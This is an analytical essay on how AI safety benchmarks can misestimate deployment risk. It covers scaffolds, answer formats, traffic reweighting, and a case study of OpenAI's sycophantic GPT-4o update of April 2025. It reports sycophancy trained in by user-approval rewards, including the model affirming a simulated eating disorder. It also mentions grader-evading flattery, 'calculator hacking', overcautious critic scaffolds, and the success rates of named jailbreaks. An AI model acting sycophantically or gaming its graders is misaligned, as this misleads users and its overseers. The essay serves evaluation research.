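The formula that turns verdicts into a score can also create a measurement gap. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label 571 records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so

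F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

Five of the 21 models that gave usable answers scored lower than the program, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. The program would score only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records.

Another of the four, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest models in the audit, had the safest score on it, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. A safe score on AgentHarm can therefore reflect incompetence, and a model that scores well for that reason may become more dangerous when its developer makes it more capable.

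### The same questions in two formats

Many safety benchmarks use multiple choice because a program can check the answers, but users rarely offer a chatbot a list of options. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five leading models of February 2026 the same 220 items in both formats. The table gives the share of safe or correct answers, with differences calculated before rounding:

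| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (not just agreeing with the user's opinion) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common false beliefs) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (not a safety test) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety tests, the format changed the score by about 5 to 20 points. BBQ had the smallest change, but its failure rate was still about seven times as high in multiple choice as in open answers. The format also changed how the models ranked on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 resisted it best in multiple choice (57.1%, against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6), while Opus did best in open answers (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

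The experiment changed the scorer along with the answer format. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a judge model scored the open ones, so a lenient judge could produce part of the difference. That part would belong to the measurement gap. Showing the sycophantic option could also make a model more likely to choose it. This would be a real effect of the prompt and belong to the prompt-mix gap, since an open question is a different item from the same question with options. Gringras had a model audit 30 of the open BBQ answers, and it found no lenient verdicts, but this was a small check on one of the tests.

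### Four ways of running the same model

A scaffold is software around a model that splits tasks, calls tools or combines several model calls. In the main study, Gringras compared direct calls to six models with three scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer, which the first copy may then revise.
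- Map-reduce has the model split the task into sub-questions, answers each one in a separate call, and combines the results in a final call.

The study used the three safety tests above and a fourth that checks whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that sound harmful. After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained. The overall share of safe answers was 75.9% for direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. The share with map-reduce was 7.3 points lower than for direct calls (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one additional failure in about 14 queries.

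The items and the scoring rules stayed the same, so these results mainly reflect the behaviour-change gap. They also include some scoring error, because the software sometimes could not find an answer in a response and counted the response as unsafe. On the multiple-choice tests, Opus lost 14.7 points under map-reduce but 10.7 when Gringras excluded unreadable answers, so the other 4 points come from the scoring.

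Much of the loss occurred because, when the model split a multiple-choice question, the answer options almost never reached the calls that worked on its parts, although the final call still had them. Gringras put the options back for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models but none of the smaller loss for Llama 4.

The 7.3 points are therefore a poor forecast for any product. Users' questions seldom have answer options to lose, so the same scaffold might do less damage there. Or it might do more, by dropping something more important, such as an early remark in a conversation that reveals what the user intends. An experiment on benchmark items can measure the behaviour-change gap only if the scaffold affects users' prompts in the same way as it affects those items.

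Some models also changed in opposite directions, which the average doesn't show. Under map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. Opus's lead shrank from 38 points to about 2, while the average over five models changed by only 0.4 points. As a possible explanation, Gringras suggests that the sub-questions sometimes repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus's sub-questions did so for half of the items and Llama 4's for a quarter, and both models were much more sycophantic on those items. Gringras found this correlation afterwards, so it can't establish the cause.

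The multi-agent scaffold had little overall effect, but it changed the kind of mistake models made on BBQ. Each BBQ question asks about a person in a passage, and if the passage doesn't contain the answer, the correct response is that nobody can tell. With the scaffold's critic, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the unanswerable questions and fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the answerable ones. In a separate experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls constant and changed only the reviewer's instructions. Mild instructions moved BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points for every model, while aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered it by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. Most of the lost accuracy came from the answerable questions. Whether such excessive caution is a safety failure is a question about the measurement gap.

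Scaffolds also affect tests of ability. Messing re-analysed results from 17 models under six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer tasks. The leaderboard's intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. Once Messing allowed for new tasks and for differences in how well each model works with each scaffold, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

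Gringras's scaffolds are basic and lack web search and memory, and the tests cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals rather than catastrophic misuse. Opus helped build the test software, which could have favoured it. With Opus excluded, the loss under map-reduce is 5.6 points. None of these comparisons varied whether a model recognised that it was being tested, which could change its behaviour even with identical software.

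### A reliability somewhere between 0 and 0.879

Gringras also calculated G for a model's average safety score, with benchmarks and scaffolds as random facets. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the study as reporting near-zero generalizability across benchmarks. This matches Gringras's project page for an earlier version, which gives G = 0.000 and describes rankings that "reverse completely", but the revised analysis does not support that conclusion.

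An interval from 0 to 0.879 is compatible with both a useless average and a very good one. It is so wide because it comes from only five models. Gringras had to leave out Gemini 3 Pro because an older Gemini model had answered the sycophancy questions meant for it. Gringras calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing five models at random with replacement, and such a draw contains on average only 3.4 different models. Small panels easily produce misleading patterns. In their audit, Wang and colleagues first found that models that did better on AgentHarm did worse at recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

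The estimate also depends heavily on the analysis. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy test, 0.37 with a method that can include the sixth model, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions. An estimate of exactly zero usually means that the standard formula for the variance between models gave a negative number, which analysts replaced with zero. Even a true G of zero would mean that the average score gives no information about which model is safer under other conditions, not that the order consistently reverses.

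G also depends on how much the models differ. The estimated standard deviation between models is about 2.6 points, so G = 0.251 implies a relative error of about 4.5 points. With the same error and a standard deviation of 10 points between models, G would be about 0.83. A low G may therefore mean only that five leading models had similar averages. It also does not show that any single test is unreliable, because the average combines four different properties, and a model can be good at one and bad at another.

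Gringras's practical conclusion depends only on the width of the interval. A developer who wants to approve a model based on one average score needs evidence that the average is reliable, and this study provides none. Testing under more conditions would help somewhat, since Gringras projects that G would rise to 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds.

A developer who will release one model in one scaffold can treat both as fixed facets and test that combination directly. For Opus with map-reduce, the relevant sycophancy figure is then 32.2%, rather than the 49.0% from direct calls or the average over five models. The scorer remains a random facet unless the developer has a reason to trust one scorer's definition of harm over the others.

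## Weighting benchmark failures by what users actually ask: AIR 2024 and WildChat

A developer who tests exactly the model and scaffold that users will get still faces the prompt-mix gap, because users send other kinds of prompts than the benchmark contains. The cheapest correction keeps the benchmark's results and changes only their weights. The developer sorts the items into categories, finds out how common each category is among real prompts, and calculates

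estimated rate = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₖqₖ.

Here w is a category's share of real traffic, and q is the model's failure rate on the benchmark's items in that category. Pollsters make the same correction when their sample has too many pensioners and too few students. In the earlier 200-item example, the formula gives the true rate of 0.12% when hard prompts make up 0.1% of traffic.

The formula worked there because the example met two conditions. Every kind of prompt that mattered appeared in the benchmark, and prompts within a category were as hard in the benchmark as in use. If m is the failure rate on users' own prompts in a category, the error that remains when these conditions fail is

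M − estimated rate = w₁(m₁ − q₁) + … + wₖ(mₖ − qₖ) + w₀m₀,

where w₀ is the share of traffic that fits none of the categories and m₀ is the failure rate on it. Even a perfect correction gives M, the failure rate on users' prompts under test conditions. The behaviour-change and measurement gaps stay as they were.

Kaur (2026) says in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that any claim about deployment requires at least test prompts that match deployment prompts, a large enough sample, and evidence that the model's robustness extends beyond the prompts tested.

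### A survey of 210 benchmarks and a worked calibration

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 81% test only predefined, known risks, such as bias or a fixed list of jailbreaks, and that 79% report safety mainly or only as a pass-fail proportion. Only two tested for failures that nobody had foreseen. The researchers classified the benchmarks by hand and call the counts indicative.

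The 81% matters for the coverage condition, because a developer cannot weight a risk that has no items. The sycophancy of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o was one such risk. Pass-fail proportions are less of a problem, because q is itself a proportion. But if a developer publishes only the average over all categories, nobody outside the company can reweight it.

Yu and colleagues demonstrated the correction on AIR 2024, the AIR-Bench prompts that Broadwater and Broadwater reran. These prompts cover risks named in government regulations and company policies. Yu and colleagues took the traffic shares from *WildChat*, a public set of about a million real conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected it by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024 in exchange for permission to publish the chats. They also ran OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags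 text by topic, over the prompts. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of AIR prompts that a model did not refuse by the share of WildChat prompts with the corresponding flag.

The calculation for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku, the largest and smallest of Anthropic's models of early 2024, looks like this:

| Category | Share of WildChat prompts | Refusal rate, Opus | Refusal rate, Haiku | Weighted rate, Opus | Weighted rate, Haiku |
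|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 0.688 | 0.806 | 1.85% | 1.15% |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.14% | 0.12% |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 0.910 | 0.951 | 0.013% | 0.007% |
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Sum | | | | 2.0% | 1.3% |

(A summary table in the paper's main text swaps the figures for sexual content and violence. The full results in its appendix have them the right way round.)

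Across AIR 2024, Opus refuses slightly more often than Haiku (0.844 against 0.827), but its weighted failure rate is about 50% higher. Yu and colleagues write that the calibration "preserves model rankings", but in their own results for 20 models, Opus falls from second place to fifth, and Llama 3 8B rises from seventh to third, with a weighted failure rate of 1.4%.

They also conclude that systems with similar scores can differ by an order of magnitude in implied risk. Their results show a difference of that size between categories, since the same 90% refusal rate gives a weighted rate 7.5 times as high for sexual content as for violence. Models differ less. The highest sum over the four categories, 4.9% for Command R, is about four times the lowest, 1.2% for Claude 3 Sonnet.

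### Why Haiku overtakes Opus

Haiku refuses at least as often as Opus in each of the four categories, so its weighted refusal rate would be at least as high as Opus's under any weights. The reversal therefore comes from the categories covered, not from WildChat's proportions. The weighted rate covers four of AIR 2024's 16 broad categories, while the overall refusal rate covers all of them. Opus must refuse more often than Haiku across the other 12, which include fraud, cyberattacks and privacy violations. The moderation tool has no flags for these, so the calculation in effect gives them a weight of zero.

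Opus could regain its lead if harmful requests in the omitted categories were common enough. If it fails on them 5 percentage points less often than Haiku, they would have to make up about 14% of all traffic to close the 0.72-point gap, which is implausibly high for an ordinary chatbot. The reversal in how often the two models fail to refuse is therefore fairly robust. But sexual content accounts for 0.70 of the 0.72 points, so which model does less harm depends almost entirely on whether answering those prompts is harmful.

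These are 2024 models, and AIR 2024 no longer separates the best systems well. Stanford AIMS Lab's data page for the benchmark, *AIR-Bench 2024*, lists 66 models and marks the benchmark as saturated. A similar reversal could still occur. In the Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), GPT-5 scores higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 overall (0.93 to 0.90) but lower on content safety (0.83 to 0.88), the group that contains all four categories Yu and colleagues weighted.

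Reweighting also makes a score less precise when one category dominates. Sexual content supplies more than 90% of Opus's weighted rate, so almost all the chance error comes from that category's items, however many prompts the whole benchmark has. If the category had 150 items, the standard error for new items would be about 3.8 points on Opus's 31.2% failure rate there, and 0.22 points on its weighted rate of 2.0%.

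Yu and colleagues suggest that benchmarks could instead sample prompts in proportion to their real prevalence. The plain average would then reflect real use, but most of the items would be ordinary requests. A benchmark of AIR 2024's size with WildChat's proportions would have about 340 prompts on sexual content, 45 on violence, 8 on hate and 3 on self-harm. Testing every category thoroughly and applying the weights afterwards gives much better estimates for the rare categories.

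### Whose traffic supplies the weights

WildChat's users were anonymous and came to a free service on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, often through links on Reddit. Zhao and colleagues warn that this may have attracted people with more toxic requests than usual. The moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, compared with 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public set of chats.

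The differences can be far larger. Zhao and colleagues applied the same tool to ShareGPT, which contains ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. They found sexual content in 0.08% of the conversations, violence in 0.06%, and no hate or self-harm. With those weights, Opus's rate is 0.035% instead of 2.0%, and Haiku's is 0.025% instead of 1.3%. The ranking stays the same, but the estimates are more than fifty times lower. People are presumably reluctant to share their sexual chats, so ShareGPT probably errs in the opposite direction from WildChat.

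Traffic also varies between products. In *ShareChat* (2025), a later collection of shared conversations, the mean toxicity score was 0.0407 for chats with Claude, 0.0146 for ChatGPT and 0.0088 for Perplexity. Yu and colleagues weighted every developer's models by the mix of requests from users of OpenAI's models, which is reasonable for comparing them on equal terms. A company estimating failures for its own product needs the mix from its own users.

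The weights also depend on which tool classifies the traffic. A second classifier, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of WildChat's user messages, but only 3.73% were flagged by both Detoxify and the moderation tool. At least one of the two flagged 10.46%, and when Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic. Using the moderation tool alone may therefore make the weights too low. On the other hand, the four shares that Yu and colleagues used add up to 6.91%, more than the total the moderation tool flagged, so some prompts must carry two flags and be counted twice.

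### A flagged topic and a harmful request

A flag for sexual content means a prompt is about sex, whereas AIR 2024's prompts ask for things that a law or company policy forbids. Someone writing a love scene for a novel can get the same flag as someone who wants sexual images of a real person, but only the second resembles a benchmark item. If a fifth of the flagged prompts were harmful requests and Opus answered the rest harmlessly, its rate for sexual content would fall from 1.85% to 0.37%.

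The estimate can also be too low, because a polite request for help with a scam gets no flag. Most of the remaining 94% of WildChat's messages also have no flag, and the calculation assigns no failures to any of that 94%. If Opus failed on 1% of them, that would add 0.94 percentage points to its 2.0% failure rate.

Even among harmful requests on one topic, wording greatly affects how often they succeed. Zhao and colleagues counted how often users sent jailbreaks that were circulating online and how often these drew a flagged reply. Narotica, which demands erotic stories, drew one 62% of the time, compared with 16% for the older "Do Anything Now". Only 211 users sent Narotica, for a total of 3,903 times. A small group can thus determine how hard a category's prompts are on average, and that average may shift when they leave or find a better jailbreak. Narrower categories would help, for instance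 by separating jailbreaks from plain requests, but each would have fewer items and need its own estimate of prevalence.

WildChat also contains the models' replies, which allow a rough check of this method. Weighting AIR 2024 results in the same way gives 3.3% for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 3.8% for the March version. Together those versions handled about 70% of WildChat's conversations. The moderation tool flagged 5.18% of the replies users received. The estimates are of the same order of magnitude as that figure, but this is a weak test because even a model that never refused could not have had a weighted rate above 6.91%. It is also unclear whether the estimates or the flagged rate are closer to the rate of harm. Users' prompts may have been more effective than the benchmark's at eliciting harmful replies, or the tool may have flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

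### Volume and severity

The weighted rate treats all failures as equally bad, so rare categories barely affect it. If Opus complied with every self-harm prompt, its rate would rise only from 2.00% to 2.05%. A clean result in such a category can also look more reassuring than it is. Claude 3 Sonnet refused all of the self-harm prompts, so its weighted rate for self-harm is zero. But by Kaur's calculation, it takes 138 prompts without a failure to halve the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5%. Kaur audited eight sets of safety tests on this basis and found current benchmarks adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

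To include severity, Yu and colleagues multiply the failure rate by the prevalence and by the average loss per failure. Their example is a platform with 1,000 daily users whose model sometimes reproduces copyrighted text:

0.6% (failure rate) × 1% (prevalence) × 0.2% (chance of a lawsuit) × 3.65 million queries × $31,591 ≈ $14,000 a year.

Yu and colleagues offer this as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and several of the inputs are crude. The 1% is the share of WildChat prompts that used any well-known jailbreak, whether or not they involved copyright. The $31,591 is the centre of past damages awards on a logarithmic scale, which is much lower than their average because a few awards were very large. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread given in the paper, the average award is about $400,000 and the expected liability is about $180,000 a year.

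They also tested chatbots from 2026 on mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers, and multiplied the results by estimates of how many teenagers use each product. For suicide attempts that led to injury, the potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5. Both models fell below the required standard in 12.5% of cases, and the difference came from ChatGPT's far larger audience. GPT-5.6 Sol had about 20 times as many of these conversations, so its potential harm per conversation was lower. A public health agency would want the total, but a parent choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation.

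Yu and colleagues describe benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on deployment risk, but their own calibration gives a lower rate for actual use. Opus fails on 15.6% of AIR 2024 and, by their estimate, on 2.0% of users' prompts, even though WildChat's traffic is unusually toxic. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies partly on AIR 2024 results, similarly describes benchmark performance as "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture". That description is wrong about the rate of failure but right about the range of harms, since the index lists several that no benchmark captures, such as psychosis linked to chatbots.

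### Identical evidence, different decisions

Better traffic data could fix many of these problems, but some information is missing from the benchmark results. Suppose two models have the same failure rate in every category of a single-turn benchmark, but one of them gives in when a user keeps asking. The two models will have the same weighted failure rate under any choice of weights, even though a company whose customers have long conversations should approve only the model that doesn't give in. This situation is common, since 68% of the benchmarks in the survey by Yu and colleagues use isolated single turns, while about 41% of WildChat's conversations have more than one.

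Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, state the limit in general form. Let E(s) be all the evidence a benchmark records about system s, and D(s) the right decision about it. The benchmark is complete for that decision if the right decision is always the same for systems with identical evidence, or equivalently if D(s) = φ(E(s)) for some function φ. A reweighted score is a statistic T = h(E), calculated from the same evidence. If T determined the decision through some function ψ, then D would equal ψ(h(E)), a function of E, so the benchmark would already be complete. Reweighting can make the evidence easier to use, but it can't distinguish between systems with identical evidence.

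Mansouri and Arai show how severe this problem can be in a synthetic experiment. Each candidate system is a point in an eight-dimensional space, and each measurement records its position along one direction. The four benchmark measurements covered only three independent directions, and the deployment response depended partly on directions they did not cover. Mansouri and Arai then used conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from past errors so that it should contain 95% of new outcomes. The intervals contained 94.98% of outcomes on the measured response but only 10.07% on the deployment response. Calibrating on the deployment response itself raised coverage to 94.42%.

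Mansouri and Arai designed the space to contain a hidden direction, so the 10.07% figure can't be used as a forecast for language models. Their tests on real data cover chemicals, materials and image classifiers.

In one of those tests, seven laboratory assays of a chemical served as the benchmark, and the decision depended on an eighth. Mansouri and Arai classed 97.9% of the evidence as mixed, meaning that compounds with the same seven results differed on the eighth. Predicting the majority result within each group was still wrong for only 1.19% of compounds. A single exception makes a group mixed, so almost no safety benchmark would be complete by this standard. The low error rate is not very reassuring either, because positive results were rare. In a companion calculation, using the seven assays removed only 15% of the errors made by giving every compound the same verdict.

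The remedy is to measure the missing response. When Mansouri and Arai ran the eighth assay on every compound that the first seven did not settle, errors fell to 0.027%, but they had to run it on more than 99% of the compounds. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to test it in long conversations before approving it for them.

A trusted assumption can sometimes replace the measurement. In another synthetic experiment, knowing how the hidden response related to the measured one raised the share of candidates that could be safely decided from 16.1% to 97.0%. Reweighting uses an assumption in the same way, namely that prompts within a category are equally hard in the benchmark and in use. Benchmark results alone cannot confirm this, but a developer can check it by testing the model on a sample of users' own prompts from each category, taken from WildChat or a similar collection.

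## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a failure that the tests did not cover

A developer can test a model on real prompts and still misjudge it by measuring the wrong property of its replies. In April 2025 OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on a small number of users. Those users liked it, and OpenAI released it to everyone. Four days after the release began, the company started withdrawing it because it was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear.

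### The release and the rollback

OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The fuller account explains that OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Memory, the feature that carries information about a user from one chat to the next, made the problem worse in some cases.

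The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April, the release date given at the start of the fuller account. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By the company's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

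Some of the replies users saw were silly, and others were dangerous. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied.

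Such examples prove that the failure existed, but OpenAI gave no rate for it in either of its accounts. The rollback did not end the sycophancy. OpenAI described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the sycophantic versions. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that "the last couple of" updates had the fault.

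### The evidence before release

OpenAI had four kinds of evidence about the update, including an A/B test, which compares the results for users given the new version and users who keep the old one.

| Evidence | Prompts | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | fixed sets | mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, usefulness | generally good |
| Safety evaluations | mostly requests from malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | whether answers met its safety standard | among the best candidates |
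| A/B test | whatever a small number of users sent | thumbs up or down, preferences between replies, usage | users liked it |
| Expert testers | their own conversations | how the model felt to use | slightly "off" |

OpenAI did not give these results equal weight. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then chose one candidate, known internally as HH, because users in the A/B test preferred its replies and were more likely to come back the next day. Selecting for user approval also favours anything that raises approval, including flattery. The expert testers gave their opinion on HH after this selection, and OpenAI launched it despite their doubts because of the positive signals from users.

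The two sources differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

### Offline tests without an item for the behaviour

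OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so it had no fixed-set sycophancy rate to estimate, even if some prompts in its other evaluations happened to invite flattery. Error bars on the other scores could describe uncertainty only about the behaviour those scores measured, such as solving mathematics problems or refusing harmful requests.

Reweighting would not have helped, because it requires the benchmark to cover every kind of failure that matters. Suppose users ask for an opinion on a personal plan in 5% of conversations, and an update raises the share of harmful flattery in those conversations from 4% to 20%. The overall rate of harmful flattery rises from 0.2% to 1.0%, but scores on the existing tests may not change, and reweighting unchanged scores cannot reveal the increase.

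The failure was a prompt-mix gap if the test sets had no requests for personal advice. It was a measurement gap if they had such requests but the scorer ignored flattery, in which case OpenAI could have found the problem by regrading the saved responses. OpenAI's explanation, that the tests "weren't broad or deep enough", could describe either gap.

### A random sample with the wrong outcome

The A/B test avoided most of these problems. Its prompts came from real users during the test, so it was a random design if OpenAI assigned users at random, as is usual. The item-sampling gap was then ordinary chance error, and the prompt-mix gap was small as long as people asked for similar things after the release. There was no behaviour-change gap because the model was already in real use. Only the measurement gap was still large, because OpenAI recorded whether people approved of the replies, not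 whether the replies harmed them.

With flattery, approval can rise because harm rises. A noisy measure of harm would have been less of a problem, since a larger sample averages out the noise. In a made-up case, 10% of users describe a bad plan. They approve of a reply 80% of the time if the model endorses the plan and 40% if it objects. Other users approve 70% of the time. The old model endorses 10% of the bad plans and the new one endorses 60%.

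| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among users with a bad plan | 44% | 64% |
| Approval among all users | 67.4% | 69.4% |
| Conversations in which the model endorses a bad plan | 1% | 6% |

The new model scores two points higher, even though it endorses six times as many bad plans. With 100,000 rated replies for each model, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 points, so the result is highly significant. Recruiting more users would only make OpenAI more confident in the wrong choice, much as extra participants increased confidence in the wrong conclusion in Clark's experiments with nouns and verbs.

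OpenAI had also trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were among the measures in the A/B test. Testing with new prompts from new users did not remove the resulting bias, because the training had targeted the outcome measure itself. By contrast, when a developer has trained on a benchmark's items, drawing new items can remove the bias.

Usage is no safer as a measure. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month-long study. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used it most. Heavy use may be a symptom of distress rather than its cause, but a daily return rate counts these people as successes either way. The journalists also found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT,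 over a longer period than the few days of the April update. OpenAI missed the scale of such conversations at the time because its investigators were looking for other problems, such as fraud and foreign influence operations.

Another limitation was too much focus on short-term feedback, which OpenAI blamed in its first account, along with too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy a week of praise but regret a decision months later. OpenAI proposed giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which would detect that regret but miss a user who remains happy with a chatbot that reinforces a delusion.

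### What OpenAI changed and what it has published since

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good, and planned an optional "alpha" phase before some releases in which users could give direct feedback. Volunteers may notice things that ratings don't capture, but they are not a random sample, and counting how many of them like the model would repeat the original mistake.

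The first published figures came three months later, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could draw a bad response, the latest GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145, where lower is better. GPT-5's fast chat model scored 0.052, which is 64% lower, and its reasoning model scored 0.040. OpenAI also graded a random sample of replies from early A/B tests of the chat model and found that sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. A/B tests had missed the problem in April, when they measured users' approval rather than sycophancy.

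Relative improvements were similar on the fixed set and in live traffic, which is some evidence that the fixed set is a fair guide to changes in this behaviour. But OpenAI gave only percentage reductions for live traffic. A fall of 69% could mean a drop from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 0.1% to about 0.03%, so the deployment rate can't be calculated from these figures. OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with the GPT-4o version then in use, not with the withdrawn update. It had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced the published results, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid the flattery that the grader detects while keeping subtler forms.

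Later publications mostly cover narrower harms. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, it announced that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, according to a post quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. The announcement contained no numbers. In October OpenAI introduced new test sets for sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published in November, has no sycophancy figure but compares fixed tests with A/B tests for mental health, emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on the chatbot) and self-harm.

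On emotional reliance, the reasoning model GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the fixed set but better in live traffic, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the live result. The fixed conversations are typically very long and contain bad replies from earlier models, so a model can get worse at recovering from those replies while improving in ordinary chats. For most of the other comparisons, the live results had wide error bars because the harms were so rare and the A/B tests so small.

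OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) has no sycophancy section among its safety evaluations. OpenAI instead tested how the model handled mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in long conversations with simulated users, and found no increase in undesirable responses on these topics during online experiments. The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra has chapters on health, hallucinations and alignment, but lists no sycophancy section in any of them.

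The closest published production figures for 2026 are in Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by OpenAI researchers that tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. None of the 20 is sycophancy as such, but two are related to it:

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging harmful dependence on the chatbot | 12.6 | 32.1 |
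| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 5.2 |

The samples contained about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. The increase in the first row is much too large to be due to chance, but the increase in the second row could be. Praise for a bad business plan would fall into neither category, so we can't tell from these figures whether everyday flattery has become more or less common since August 2025. More records may become public through the courts or regulators. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI in June 2026 with a subpoena that covers sycophancy, among other subjects.

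A sycophancy grader also protects only against a known failure. To find unknown failures, a person or a model has to read a sample of replies without a fixed list of faults to look for. Williams and colleagues conclude that such an audit would have caught calculator hacking, a later and unrelated fault in GPT-5.1, before release.

### Judgement or measurement

The software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated tests and A/B results. On this view, the company had the evidence it needed and ignored it. OpenAI largely agrees. It calls the launch "the wrong call" and writes that it should have paid more attention to the testers.

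Other evidence besides the testers' remarks supports this view. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Testing for sycophancy was feasible, because Anthropic had developed a test in 2022. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's own evaluations were under way but unfinished, and OpenAI chose to release the update without them.

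The best defence of OpenAI's decision is that the A/B test produced quantitative results, while the testers had only an impression. Testers can detect a fault, but a few conversations cannot establish how often it occurs among hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI has also not published how often its testers felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, and if the testers had objected to most of them, another objection would have been weak evidence of a problem.

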